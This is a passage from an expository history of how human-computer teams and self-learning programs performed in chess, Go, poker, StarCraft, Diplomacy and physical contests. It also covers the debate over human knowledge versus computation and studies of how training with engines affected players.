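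Time limits also affected the error ranking. The computers' strong showing came from a series of engine matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves. Freestyle players usually had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a small increment, so the extra time could account for some of the computers' advantage.

An engine's assessments can also be biased if the players used a close relative of it. Regan's earlier study relied on Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so their moves could have matched Rybka 3's because the programs tended to choose the same moves, including the same mistakes. Stockfish 4 reduced this problem, since only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed during the tournaments. But it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, so it could still mark a good move as an error if the players had analyzed the position more deeply. Regan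 argues that weaker analysis can still detect differences in overall quality across thousands of positions.

Many teams consulted several engines, which may also explain the high matching rate. When two engines choose the same move, a third is more likely to choose it too, even if the person contributes no chess judgment. The freestyle data also covered the whole series, including engines playing alone, so the 85 places are evidence for freestyle entries as a group and only indirect evidence of a positive human margin.

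### When chess skill stopped predicting success

Krakowski and colleagues asked who did well in these events. They identified 112 members of the international chess federation who had entered centaur or engine tournaments, then collected their ordinary games from 2000 to 2017. In the engine tournaments, people selected and tuned the programs but did not choose the moves. The players' average rating was slightly above 1,800, about the federation's average, and their engines averaged 3,155.

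The researchers estimated how a player's ordinary Elo rating affected the chance of winning a game rather than drawing, after controlling for the opponent's rating, age, the time limit and other factors.

| | Conventional chess | Centaur chess | Engine chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games analysed | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Effect of one Elo point on the log odds of a win | 0.0048 | 0.0001 | −0.0208 |
| p-value | below 0.0001 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

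In conventional chess, an extra 100 rating points multiplied the odds of winning rather than drawing by about 1.6 (e^0.48), compared with 1.01 (e^0.01) in centaur chess. This contrast is real, because the centaur sample is large enough to leave room for only a small positive effect. The engine sample is much too small to support a similar conclusion, and its negative coefficient is compatible with a large effect in either direction. Higher-rated players lost centaur games slightly less often, but Krakowski and colleagues consider the difference negligible.

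The engine's rating didn't predict centaur results either, in the 499 games where the researchers had it. The player's earlier record in centaur events did, and an increase of one standard deviation in that record raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. These findings support Kasparov's rule with far more games than the ZackS win, although they don't show what process made the difference. The researchers found no explanation of how players added value in engine tournaments, and suggest that competitors kept their settings secret. They also didn't control for hardware. Nielsen borrowed a faster machine from Rajlich for the fourth final and did not think he would have had much chance without it.

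The researchers could trace the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 winners, and ten of those had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Six had an official chess rating, averaging 1,994, a good club standard. Strong players were still taking part in 2005, when the average rating was 2,462 in centaur games and 2,487 in the same players' conventional games. The result also held when the researchers looked only at 2005 to 2008, so a lack of strong players probably doesn't explain it. Strong players seem to have left later, once their skill no longer gave them an advantage.

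The study compares centaurs with one another, so it does not show how much people added to the computers' play. They could have improved it greatly on every team, or made it worse. Nor does the evidence show that someone who knew no chess could have won. Nielsen, a club player himself, reported that gaps in his chess understanding had hurt him in the fourth final.

### Knowing which adviser to trust

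Skill at choosing between advisers, rather than skill at chess, might make a good centaur. Shoresh and Loewenstein isolated this ability in a simulation with two neural networks as advisers. Maia had learned from human games to play human-like moves at a rating of about 1900, while Leela had learned entirely by self-play. Both chose their moves without searching ahead. The team played any move they agreed on, and a selector picked one of the two suggestions when they disagreed. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, starting from 500 opening positions.

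In the first experiment the two advisers were about equally strong:

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team with an expert selector (best version) | 0.501 |
| Team with a learned selector | 0.544 |
| Team with an oracle | 0.799 |

The oracle shows how much a team could gain by knowing which adviser to follow. It played out both suggestions against an exact copy of the opponent, then chose the move that led to the better result. No real player has that information, but the oracle chose between the same two suggestions as the other selectors and still doubled Maia's score.

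The expert selector was a stronger Stockfish that evaluated both moves. Deeper search soon stopped helping it, even though it would have scored 0.942 at its greatest depth by playing the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to a "curse of knowledge". The expert evaluates a move as if it will play the rest of the game, so it may choose a line that Maia and Leela can't follow up correctly.

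The learned selector started with no knowledge of chess and never saw the suggested moves. During training, the program took positions where the advisers disagreed, played one game from each suggestion with the current selector choosing between the advisers, and used the results to train the next version. The final selector recovered about 36 percent of the oracle's gain over Maia, compared with 25 percent for the best expert. It had learned some chess, since it paid more attention to pieces under attack. The researchers found no sign that it was predicting the advisers' moves. It seems to have learned which adviser was more reliable in which kinds of position, much as Cramton and Stephen claimed to know their engines.

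The simulation included no people, and its selectors could not search a line more deeply or ask for a third suggestion, as the real teams did. Its results were also less encouraging for unequal teams. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia fixed and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions. With the first, the expert and the learned selector still improved on Leela alone, the expert by more. With the other two, neither did. Maia still had the better move in a few important positions, so the oracle gained considerably, but the expert and the learned selector could not identify those positions. Human players would face the same problem after 2008 as engines continued to improve.

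## How the human margin in chess shrank, 2009 to 2026

Engines kept improving after the PAL/CSS tournaments ended in 2008. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued in his book *Average Is Over* that a person with a computer played better than a computer alone, provided the person knew what they were doing. In 2013, he asked whether people were about to stop being useful in freestyle chess. *What are humans still good for?*, a post that year on his blog Marginal Revolution, lists four ways a person can help: steering an engine away from unpromising variations, having several engines re-examine positions where they disagree, deciding when to move quickly, and preparing a trap in an opening that the opposing program plays.

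Cowen expected stronger engines to erode all of these advantages except the second. Even for that one, the person would often have to look deeper to find a serious disagreement between engines, and would find it harder to say which was right. Players once knew that one program misjudged blocked pawns and another was better in endgames, but programs have fewer such recognisable weaknesses as they approach perfection.

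Whether people still added anything also depended on the time limit. Some commentators on a computer-chess forum thought they no longer did in games of 90 minutes, but still did at a day per move. In games of a minute or less, people had been unable to help for some time. Cowen thought these claims needed testing. The University at Buffalo data he cited in favour of human-machine teams wasn't enough to test them, because the large freestyle tournaments it covered stopped in 2008.

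### Ninety minutes a game in 2014

A tournament with almost exactly that time limit began three months later. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes it: 30 invited entrants all played one another, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, entrants chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had met unassisted engines in 96 games and led by 53.5 to 42.5.

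| Centaur's colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

The centaurs had an advantage because they played White more often. Averaging the two rows to correct for this gives them a score of 54 percent, a lead of about 30 Elo points. Even the uncorrected result of 24 wins to 13 is weak evidence, since two equally strong sides would split 37 decisive games at least that unevenly about one time in ten.

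Hardware also affected the result. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine called Cryptic on machines with 16 or 20 processor cores, while the most common machines in the field had four or six. Cryptic scored evenly against the centaurs, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws, so the centaurs' whole lead came from their 66 games against other engines. A fast enough machine may have made up for the lack of a human partner, although many centaurs also had a second computer.

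Nickel thought the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in the opening and almost vanished if they gained nothing there. He also said that people hurt their teams by making mistakes in operating the programs and by using time that an engine playing alone would have saved.

In a ninth-round centaur game, Erdogan Günes missed a chance to improve on his engines' analysis. He had a winning queen check but exchanged pieces into a drawn endgame because his engines rated the two choices about equally. In later tests on one machine, Houdini took 80 minutes to give the check even a minimal advantage, and Stockfish took three minutes. When the tester played the next few moves first, Stockfish found the key rook sacrifice in half a minute. Günes could have won by stepping through the line or consulting another engine. His opponent had seen the winning move in Komodo's analysis while waiting.

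Anson Williams and his helpers won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points from 29 games, one point ahead of second place (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Molina, another entrant, argued in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) that missed games and other lapses affected the standings too much to ignore. He estimated that 95 percent of the chess was high quality.

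### Kasparov's bet and the 2017 results

In April 2017, Kasparov still had no doubt that a person with a set of programs could beat the strongest single program. He told Tyler Cowen in *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (Conversations with Tyler, 2017) that the result depended on the operator, who did not need to be a very strong player, and that he himself would be a poor operator. Kasparov said he would "probably bet on the human plus machine" if a good operator ran two or three machines against a cluster running Rybka.

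That hypothetical match favoured the team. Rybka had dominated from 2007 to 2010, but Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo had displaced it by 2014. The operator would also have had several programs against one, so a win would not show how much the person contributed beyond the extra programs.

The Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament held the same year, gave him little support. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by Ozymandias (Molina's playing name), lists the results after about 20 rounds. Two engines, Zor and Soloman, led with 11.5 points from 20 games. Among entries that had played more than one game, the best-rated centaur was third with 11 points, level with two other centaurs. Overall, centaurs scored 209.5 points from 425 games, or 49 percent. That total understates any difference between the groups, because many of the games were between centaurs and the organisers paired entrants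 with similar scores. But it doesn't show the lead that centaurs had in 2014.

The list is interim, and Molina had changed some results to try to show the players' real strength. In an earlier version, he had counted wins that followed disconnections or mouse slips only when the position was clearly won. If centaurs made more such slips, his corrections improved their record. He also found eight cases in which the tournament database had labelled a centaur as an engine or the reverse. Zor had also been lucky to meet two much weaker opponents, the second of whom repeated the first one's losing line for 26 moves. About 89 percent of the games ended in draws, compared with about 67 percent in 2014, so half a point was enough to separate first place from third.

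In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by self-play, had beaten a leading conventional engine. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) concluded that people now added "absolutely nothing" to chess teams. That did not follow from the result, because no centaur, a team of a human and an engine, had taken part. A year later, Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018) said more cautiously that the age was over for now, but that a person might become useful again once several programs as strong as AlphaZero existed and disagreed about the best move.

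Cowen returned to this possibility in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). Strong engines had become more diverse, so the choice between them mattered again, but a program was now making it. His example was a system by Zahavy and his colleagues that combined up to ten programs with different strategies, starting with AlphaZero. If one approach failed, the system tried another, and it played better than AlphaZero alone. This is strong evidence that a program can choose between engines, the job Cowen had thought people would keep longest. But the system was compared with AlphaZero, not with a person choosing among the same programs, so we don't know which would play better.

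At about 90 minutes a game, the human margin was probably small by 2014 and was no longer visible by 2017. Correspondence chess gives people far more time to contribute.

### Engines and days to think

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players consult engines, databases and books, and spend days or weeks on a move. A game can last more than a year. Leonardo Ljubicic, a Croatian engineer, won the ICCF's 28th world championship with 10 points from 16 games. During the final, which began in June 2013, he spent two to three hours a day on analysis and twice that at weekends.

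In *A 30 month tournament*, Fischer (2016) used Ljubicic's victory to argue that people still improved the results and did more than pass on engine moves. His main evidence was that some players kept succeeding, which suggests that some entrants were better than others at something, whether analysis, opening research or buying computers. But, as in the León matches, no engine played alone for comparison.

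Wolff Morrow, a former United States correspondence champion, gave more specific reasons in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018). He was ranked ninth in the country and still used a computer from 2008, so expensive hardware was not essential. He listed candidate moves by type of piece, played the engine's plans forward, and made it examine moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. He thought copying an engine's moves could earn a fairly decent rating but would not take a player to the top.

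Morrow was also sure that AlphaZero could not beat him in a correspondence game if he had his engines. He could be right about this while contributing little himself, because he was claiming only that he wouldn't lose. He said that some openings had become almost useless for winning, and he expected that within 25 years a careful player with a good database and engine would effectively play solved chess.

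Winning scores in correspondence chess had already fallen a long way. Hans Berliner, who later built BKG, won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Ljubicic had four more wins than losses, and Jon Edwards had two more when he won the 32nd championship, which ended in 2022.

That final consisted of 136 games among 17 players, and 119 of the games were draws, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Slashdot's *Why Correspondence Chess Is Still Popular Among Elite Players* (2022). The draw rate of 87.5 percent was almost the same as in Ljubicic's final, but it understates how rarely most of the players beat one another. The crosstable in Edwards's *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023) shows that Steffen Bock lost 13 of his 16 games, while the other 16 players drew 116 of their 120 games against one another.

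Edwards and three others tied on nine points, each with two wins, including one against Bock. He came first by 68.25 to 68 on a tiebreak that rewarded wins against opponents who had scored well. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, acknowledges that one of his wins came from a clerical error. If that game had been a draw, he would have finished half a point behind the other three. His title is therefore poor evidence that his methods were better than theirs, let alone better than an unassisted engine.

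### A plan 40 moves long

The individual games are better evidence of what Edwards did. His most ambitious attempt to win the final was against Sergey Osipov, in a position where the pawns were largely locked and neither side could easily attack. Edwards wanted to make Black advance a pawn from b6 to b3. He could then move his king to the far corner, line up his rooks on the other side of the board and break through there.

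Edwards first provoked a neighbouring pawn to advance, which took two moves. He then spent about 40 moves shifting his pieces until Osipov pushed the b-pawn one square on move 71. Forty moves by each side are 80 plies, while the engines in Nickel's 2014 tests searched about 30 plies after several minutes. Edwards ran his engines for five days or more on each move, and they still gave more than a dozen moves the same evaluation. The engines helped him find the best square for each piece, but he had to choose the goal himself.

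A game is drawn if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. Edwards believed he could force the next pawn advance, but not within that limit. He tried another plan, but Osipov defended well and the game was drawn after 119 moves. The engine's flat evaluation did not help Edwards choose a plan, but it may have been right about the result. Edwards contributed real planning, but it did not raise his score, and an engine playing White alone could well have drawn too.

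A similar contribution had won Edwards a game in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards prepared a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight but worked because of a bishop sacrifice four moves later. The sacrifice was well within an engine's normal search depth, yet engines rejected the line for days. Edwards suspects that they stop examining lines that look lost early on. When he restarted the search just after the sacrifice, the engine evaluated the position as winning for White. Even this example isn't a clean test of human skill, since he attributes the win partly to Russian players' lack of access to powerful computers.

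According to Edwards, such wins became much harder in the two years before he wrote, once engines such as Leela and Stockfish 16 began to score positions with neural networks. He found serious errors in almost all his older games when he checked them with the new engines. Players could also consult databases of computer evaluations for every known opening move, and tables that give the exact result of any position with up to seven pieces. He thought a person's main hope was the method he had used against Osipov, pressing a small advantage through long manoeuvres behind a fixed line of pawns. He still insisted that no top player should let an engine choose the moves.

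### Why draws conceal the answer

Most strong players expect perfect chess to end in a draw, although nobody has proved this. The closer engines come to perfect play, the harder it is to detect a person's help.

A person who catches the same share of an engine's mistakes adds less to the score when the engine makes fewer of them. Suppose that a game is a draw unless exactly one side makes a losing mistake, and that an engine playing alone makes one in 4 percent of its games. A person working with the same engine catches half of these mistakes and adds none. In a match against the engine alone, the team wins 3.9 percent of the games, loses 1.9 percent and draws the rest. It scores 51 percent, a lead of 7 Elo points, and it takes nearly 600 games for that lead to exceed two standard errors. If the engine made losing mistakes in 40 percent of its games and the person still caught half, the team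 would score 60 percent, and 40 games would be enough.

Each player in the 32nd final played only 16 games, and the field had no engine-only entry for comparison. The draws in correspondence chess could mean that the human margin is zero, or that skilled people on both sides prevent losses their engines would otherwise suffer. Edwards favours the second explanation, crediting the draws to the time grandmasters put in. He challenges anyone who thinks Stockfish on a laptop would do as well to prove it.

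A test could tell these explanations apart by giving both sides the same engine, hardware and thinking time and adding a person to one side. The games would start from unbalanced openings, and the human-engine team would play each opening once as White and once as Black. Two identical engines would each average one point per pair of games, whatever the opening, so the difference between the team's average and one point would measure the human margin.

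The test would need openings on the border between a draw and a win. Each side scores one point if White's advantage is so small that both games in a pair are drawn, or so large that White wins both, so such pairs reveal little about which side is stronger. The test would also have to cover several time limits, because the disagreement since 2013 has largely been about how much time a person needs. Fixed openings would remove the preparation that Nickel considered the centaurs' main strength, so measuring its contribution would require a second series with a free choice of openings.

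No such test appears to have been published. Nickel's 96 games come closest, but neither the hardware nor the colours were equal. The ICCF has focused more on making its tournaments competitive again. Its 2023 congress in Amsterdam considered a new tiebreak, and by November 2025 the ICCF was running an experimental event for players rated around 2500, with deliberately unbalanced openings like those of the Top Chess Engine Championship.

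One entrant, Harvey Williamson, wrote in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) that 99 percent of the games would not be draws. Having so few draws could make the event more exciting without making it a better test of human skill. If the favoured side won nearly every game, players who took each side equally often would still finish level.

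## Programs that learned with less and less human input, from 2016

AlphaZero's chess results in December 2017 persuaded some commentators that people had nothing left to add. The program grew out of AlphaGo, which learned Go from human games. AlphaGo was the first of four programs in the series that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published between 2016 and 2019. Each later program did without something that people had supplied to the one before.

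### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, trying to surround territory. A position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody had written an evaluation function that judged positions well. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played at strong amateur level. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo overcame these problems.

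The team first trained a neural network, called a "policy network", to imitate human players. It learned from 30 million positions from games played on an internet Go server, and it gave a probability for every legal move. In positions it had not seen, it predicted the human move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system.

The network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A learning rule made the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely. The improved network beat the imitator in more than 80 percent of their games.

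A second network, the "value network", learned to predict the winner from a position. The team first trained it on human games, but it memorised them because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. This made the errors almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

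During a game, AlphaGo combined these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the game tree through thousands of simulated lines of play. At each position in a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N counts earlier visits, and c sets the size of the bonus. Take c as 1. A move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.4 and nine visits scores 0.54. Another with Q = 0.45, P = 0.2 and one visit scores 0.55, so the search looks at the second move next, even though its results have been worse. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. It finally played the move it had visited most.

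Human games remained useful even after self-play had produced a stronger policy. The network trained to imitate human moves worked better inside the search than the one improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues thought this was probably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had concentrated on the single best one.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, in Seoul, a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won 4–1 or better about 19 percent of the time, so the match alone left some doubt about who was stronger. AlphaGo Master, a still later version, removed that doubt by winning 60 online games against top professionals around the new year of 2017.

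### Removing the human games

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned without human games. It also dropped the hand-made input features and fast playouts of earlier versions, and replaced their two networks with one that gave both the move probabilities p and the predicted result v (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

It learned from its own search. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.3, but the search, having looked further ahead, spends 60 percent of its visits on that move. Training pushes the network's 0.3 towards 0.6, and the next search starts from the better guess. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

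l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the actual result z, the second is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's probabilities π, and the third discourages large network weights θ.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to outperform the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0 in a match. After 40 days, it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

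Despite these figures, the program needed a lot of experience. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that it played 4.9 million games against itself in the first three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. The often-repeated comparison of its four Google TPU chips with the 48 used by the version that beat Lee covers only the chips used to play, not the computation needed for learning.

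### Removing the tuning to one game

AlphaGo Zero still relied on facts about Go. A Go position stays equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected, so the program could turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero did not do this, since chess pawns move in only one direction, and it also allowed for draws. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except for the amount of random exploration, but trained a separate copy for each game.

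| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (the version that beat Lee) |
| Opponent in 100-game match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days |
| Won, drawn, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

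AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues think AlphaZero's search was less affected by a neural network's errors than Stockfish's method, alpha-beta search, would be. Alpha-beta search can pass the worst error in a branch up to its choice of move, whereas AlphaZero averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel.

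AlphaZero's chess score of 64 points from 100 games equals a lead of about 100 Elo points. Stockfish's supporters objected to the conditions, which included a fixed minute per move and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. When DeepMind published a fuller account in *Science* in 2018, with longer games and more memory for Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. This was still a clear lead, but a smaller one of about 50 Elo points.

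Specialised programs were already superhuman at chess, so AlphaZero was more novel for its generality than for its strength. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits it as the first program to show that a general approach could also be strong.

### Removing the rules from the search

AlphaZero's search needed a perfect simulator to compute how each move would change the board. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that replaced the simulator with a learned model.

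MuZero has three parts. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers, the "hidden state". The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. The third predicts move probabilities and an expected result from a hidden state. The search can therefore look many moves ahead without using the rules. Training requires only that a hidden state lead to good predictions of moves, results and rewards, so it need not correspond to a legal board.

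After a million training steps on each game, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same method learned 57 Atari video games, with 12 hours of training for each, and beat the previous best learning program on 42 of them.

MuZero still got some information from the rules. It received the list of legal moves in the actual position, and the real game determined who had won. The researchers also had to know enough about chess to give the network the last 100 positions instead of eight, because otherwise it could not predict certain draws. The method did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

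### Professionals and AlphaGo at Wuzhen

At a summit in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, DeepMind paired people with AlphaGo. The professionals Gu Li and Lian Xiao played each other in "Pair Go", each alternating moves with his own copy of the program. Lian's side won by resignation. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017) describes the game as a glimpse of how experts might use AI tools, drawing on a program's insights as well as their own intuition.

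As in Kasparov's match at León, no program played alone, so the game could not show whether either man improved on AlphaGo. Unlike the humans in centaur teams, Gu and Lian each had to choose half of their side's moves themselves, which almost certainly made both pairs weaker than AlphaGo alone.

Later that day, five world champions played as a team against AlphaGo, using a separate board to analyse variations. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* records that they lost in 254 moves and never had a real chance. Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, lost all three of his games that week. DeepMind (2017) then announced that the summit had been AlphaGo's last match event.

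Human-machine Go doesn't seem to have become a serious competition, at least not one like the PAL/CSS tournaments. The most likely reason is that Go programs improved so quickly. Centaurs still had a small lead over chess engines seventeen years after Deep Blue's win. Go programs, however, went from strong amateur play to beating the top-ranked professional in under two years, and by the end of 2017 AlphaGo Zero was rated about 1,450 points above the version that beat Lee. A player that far behind will rarely know when to overrule the machine. People might still have helped in the unusual positions that even superhuman Go programs misjudge, but nobody discovered that weakness until years later.

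### Poker without human games

Self-play has a strong theoretical justification in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If it reaches an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), the equilibrium strategy will not lose on average to any opponent, so the program does not need to know how people play.

Programs can learn by playing against themselves even in games where players can't see each other's cards. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built their poker programs around "regret", the amount a player would have gained by choosing a different action. As the program plays against itself, it adds up the regret for each action and chooses among those with positive totals in proportion to the totals. If calling has a total of 30, raising 10 and folding less than zero, it calls three-quarters of the time, raises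 one-quarter of the time and never folds. In two-player poker, the average of these strategies approaches an equilibrium.

In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger forced bet). Overnight, it computed better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used and its original strategy had not covered, so their play unintentionally guided its improvement.

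Six-player poker has no such guarantee, because equilibrium strategies that players choose separately may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports that a successor, Pluribus, nevertheless beat groups of five professionals by 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on a single 64-core server and would have cost an estimated $144 at cloud prices. The researchers kept the cost down by having Pluribus treat similar hands as identical and consider only a limited range of bets.

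### Where human play stayed useful

In StarCraft II, a war game in which players run an economy and command armies in real time, a program that starts with random actions is very unlikely to find a good plan. A player chooses among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a good plan may not produce results until thousands of steps later.

DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to play StarCraft II by imitating people. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), trained it on 971,000 recorded human games, and this phase alone made it better than about 84 percent of players. Copies of the program then competed in a league, where some were trained only to expose the others' weaknesses. The researchers still used the human games at this stage, penalising the program for drifting far from human behaviour and rewarding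 it for following openings sampled from people's games. The human data helped by steering the program towards the parts of an enormous game that were worth exploring. The final version ranked above 99.8 percent of active players, which is grandmaster level but does not establish that it could beat the champion.

Human play matters in Diplomacy for another reason, which is that a program trained only with copies of itself may not learn to cooperate with anyone else. The game's seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they need allies to do well. Two groups of drivers could each learn to drive safely among themselves, one on the left side of the road and the other on the right, and still crash when they met. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Meta's researchers trained a program by self-play on a version without negotiation, and found evidence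 that its strategy was incompatible with that of programs based on human play.

Meta's next program, Cicero, learned from human games, including the messages from about 40,000 of them. It predicted what the other players would do, chose a plan fairly close to how people play, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) reports that in 40 anonymous online games with 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice their average and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero's games with people, found that it won through strategy and was still poor at deceiving or persuading them.

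### Contests in the physical world

Robots can't play millions of real games, so they usually practise in a simulator, which is always slightly wrong. Engineers at the University of Zurich recorded real flights of their racing drone, Swift, and used the errors they measured to correct the simulator. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. The team had prepared for that course, and people coped better with unexpected conditions. In April 2025, a drone built at Delft University of Technology also beat champion pilots, this time in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi and using only one camera.

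Table tennis proved harder. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested a robot arm against 29 people of varying skill. It won 13 matches, beating all the beginners, a little over half of the intermediate players and none of the advanced ones. The robot couldn't serve, so its makers changed the rules. They had also divided the task by hand, training separate skills, such as a topspin forehand, and a controller to choose among them. Drones and table-tennis robots still depended on a kind of human engineering that AlphaZero did not need, mainly because chess can be simulated exactly and easily.

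### The bitter lesson and a reply

Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from methods that use growing amounts of computation, above all search and learning. His main examples are chess and Go.

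Go fits his account well, but chess in 1997 fits less well than he suggests. Deep Blue's builders credited its success partly to search and partly to chess knowledge they had put in by hand. Pluribus also fits less well. A simplification of poker designed by people helped it surpass professionals while running on one server, though its strength still came mostly from search and self-play.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that human ingenuity has only moved to designing the network, the training procedure, the data sets and increasingly the chips. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small pattern detector across a whole image because their designers already knew that an object can appear anywhere in it. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to credit learning with the result while ignoring this work.

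AlphaZero is a good test of the dispute because DeepMind listed the domain knowledge it had used, and MuZero shows how much of that knowledge could be removed.

| What people supplied | In AlphaZero | In MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The game | Researchers chose it and made the final result the goal | Same, with points as the goal in Atari |
| The simulator | Exact rules, used throughout the search | Legal moves and results from the real game only |
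| The network type | A convolutional network, with inputs arranged to match the board | Similar, with a longer history for chess |
| The training recipe | 800 simulations per move, a schedule of learning rates, exploration noise scaled to the number of legal moves | Largely inherited from AlphaZero |
| The computing power | 5,000 TPUs for self-play and 64 for training | 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training, of a newer type |

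Brooks is right that every row required people, but some of their choices mattered less than his argument implies. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that convolutional networks suit Go better than chess, whose pieces can act across the whole board, yet the same type of network worked for both. When they tried a simpler way of representing chess and shogi moves, the program trained slightly more slowly but ended up almost as strong.

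Brooks counts all the human work, while Sutton objects to building in what people know about chess and explicitly wants them to keep building methods that discover such knowledge. By Brooks's own measure, though, it matters that AlphaZero's designers could reuse one method for three games, while the makers of Stockfish and Elmo had spent years refining programs that could each play only one. AlphaZero needed far less human work for each additional game, but that work required experts in machine learning instead of grandmasters. These experts' work could be automated too, and by 2016 other researchers were already using programs to search for better network designs.

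## What human players did after losing, to 2026

The programs' builders moved on to other problems, but the players who had lost to the programs kept competing against one another. These players could now practise against a stronger opponent whenever they liked and use it to find the best move in any position. Several studies have tried to measure how much this improved their play.

### Chess computers as training partners

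The best early evidence comes from before Deep Blue. Commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this gap as a natural experiment. They followed 19,285 tournament players from 1970 to 2000 and compared how results in the two regions changed as each gained access.

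Access was worth about 11 Elo points, which under the Elo formula raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 to about 51.6 percent. The effect looked larger in games between Western and Soviet players, where access raised the chance of winning by 6 percentage points. The researchers also used Stockfish to evaluate the quality of 21 million moves, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance.

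The researchers knew only where players lived, not whether they used a chess computer, so other changes in Western chess could explain part of the gain. The timing is evidence against this, because Western players had no systematic advantage before 1977, gained one while only they had the machines, and lost it after 1989. The gains were also concentrated among players weaker than the best machine on sale, and were larger in countries with few tournaments, where human opponents were harder to find.

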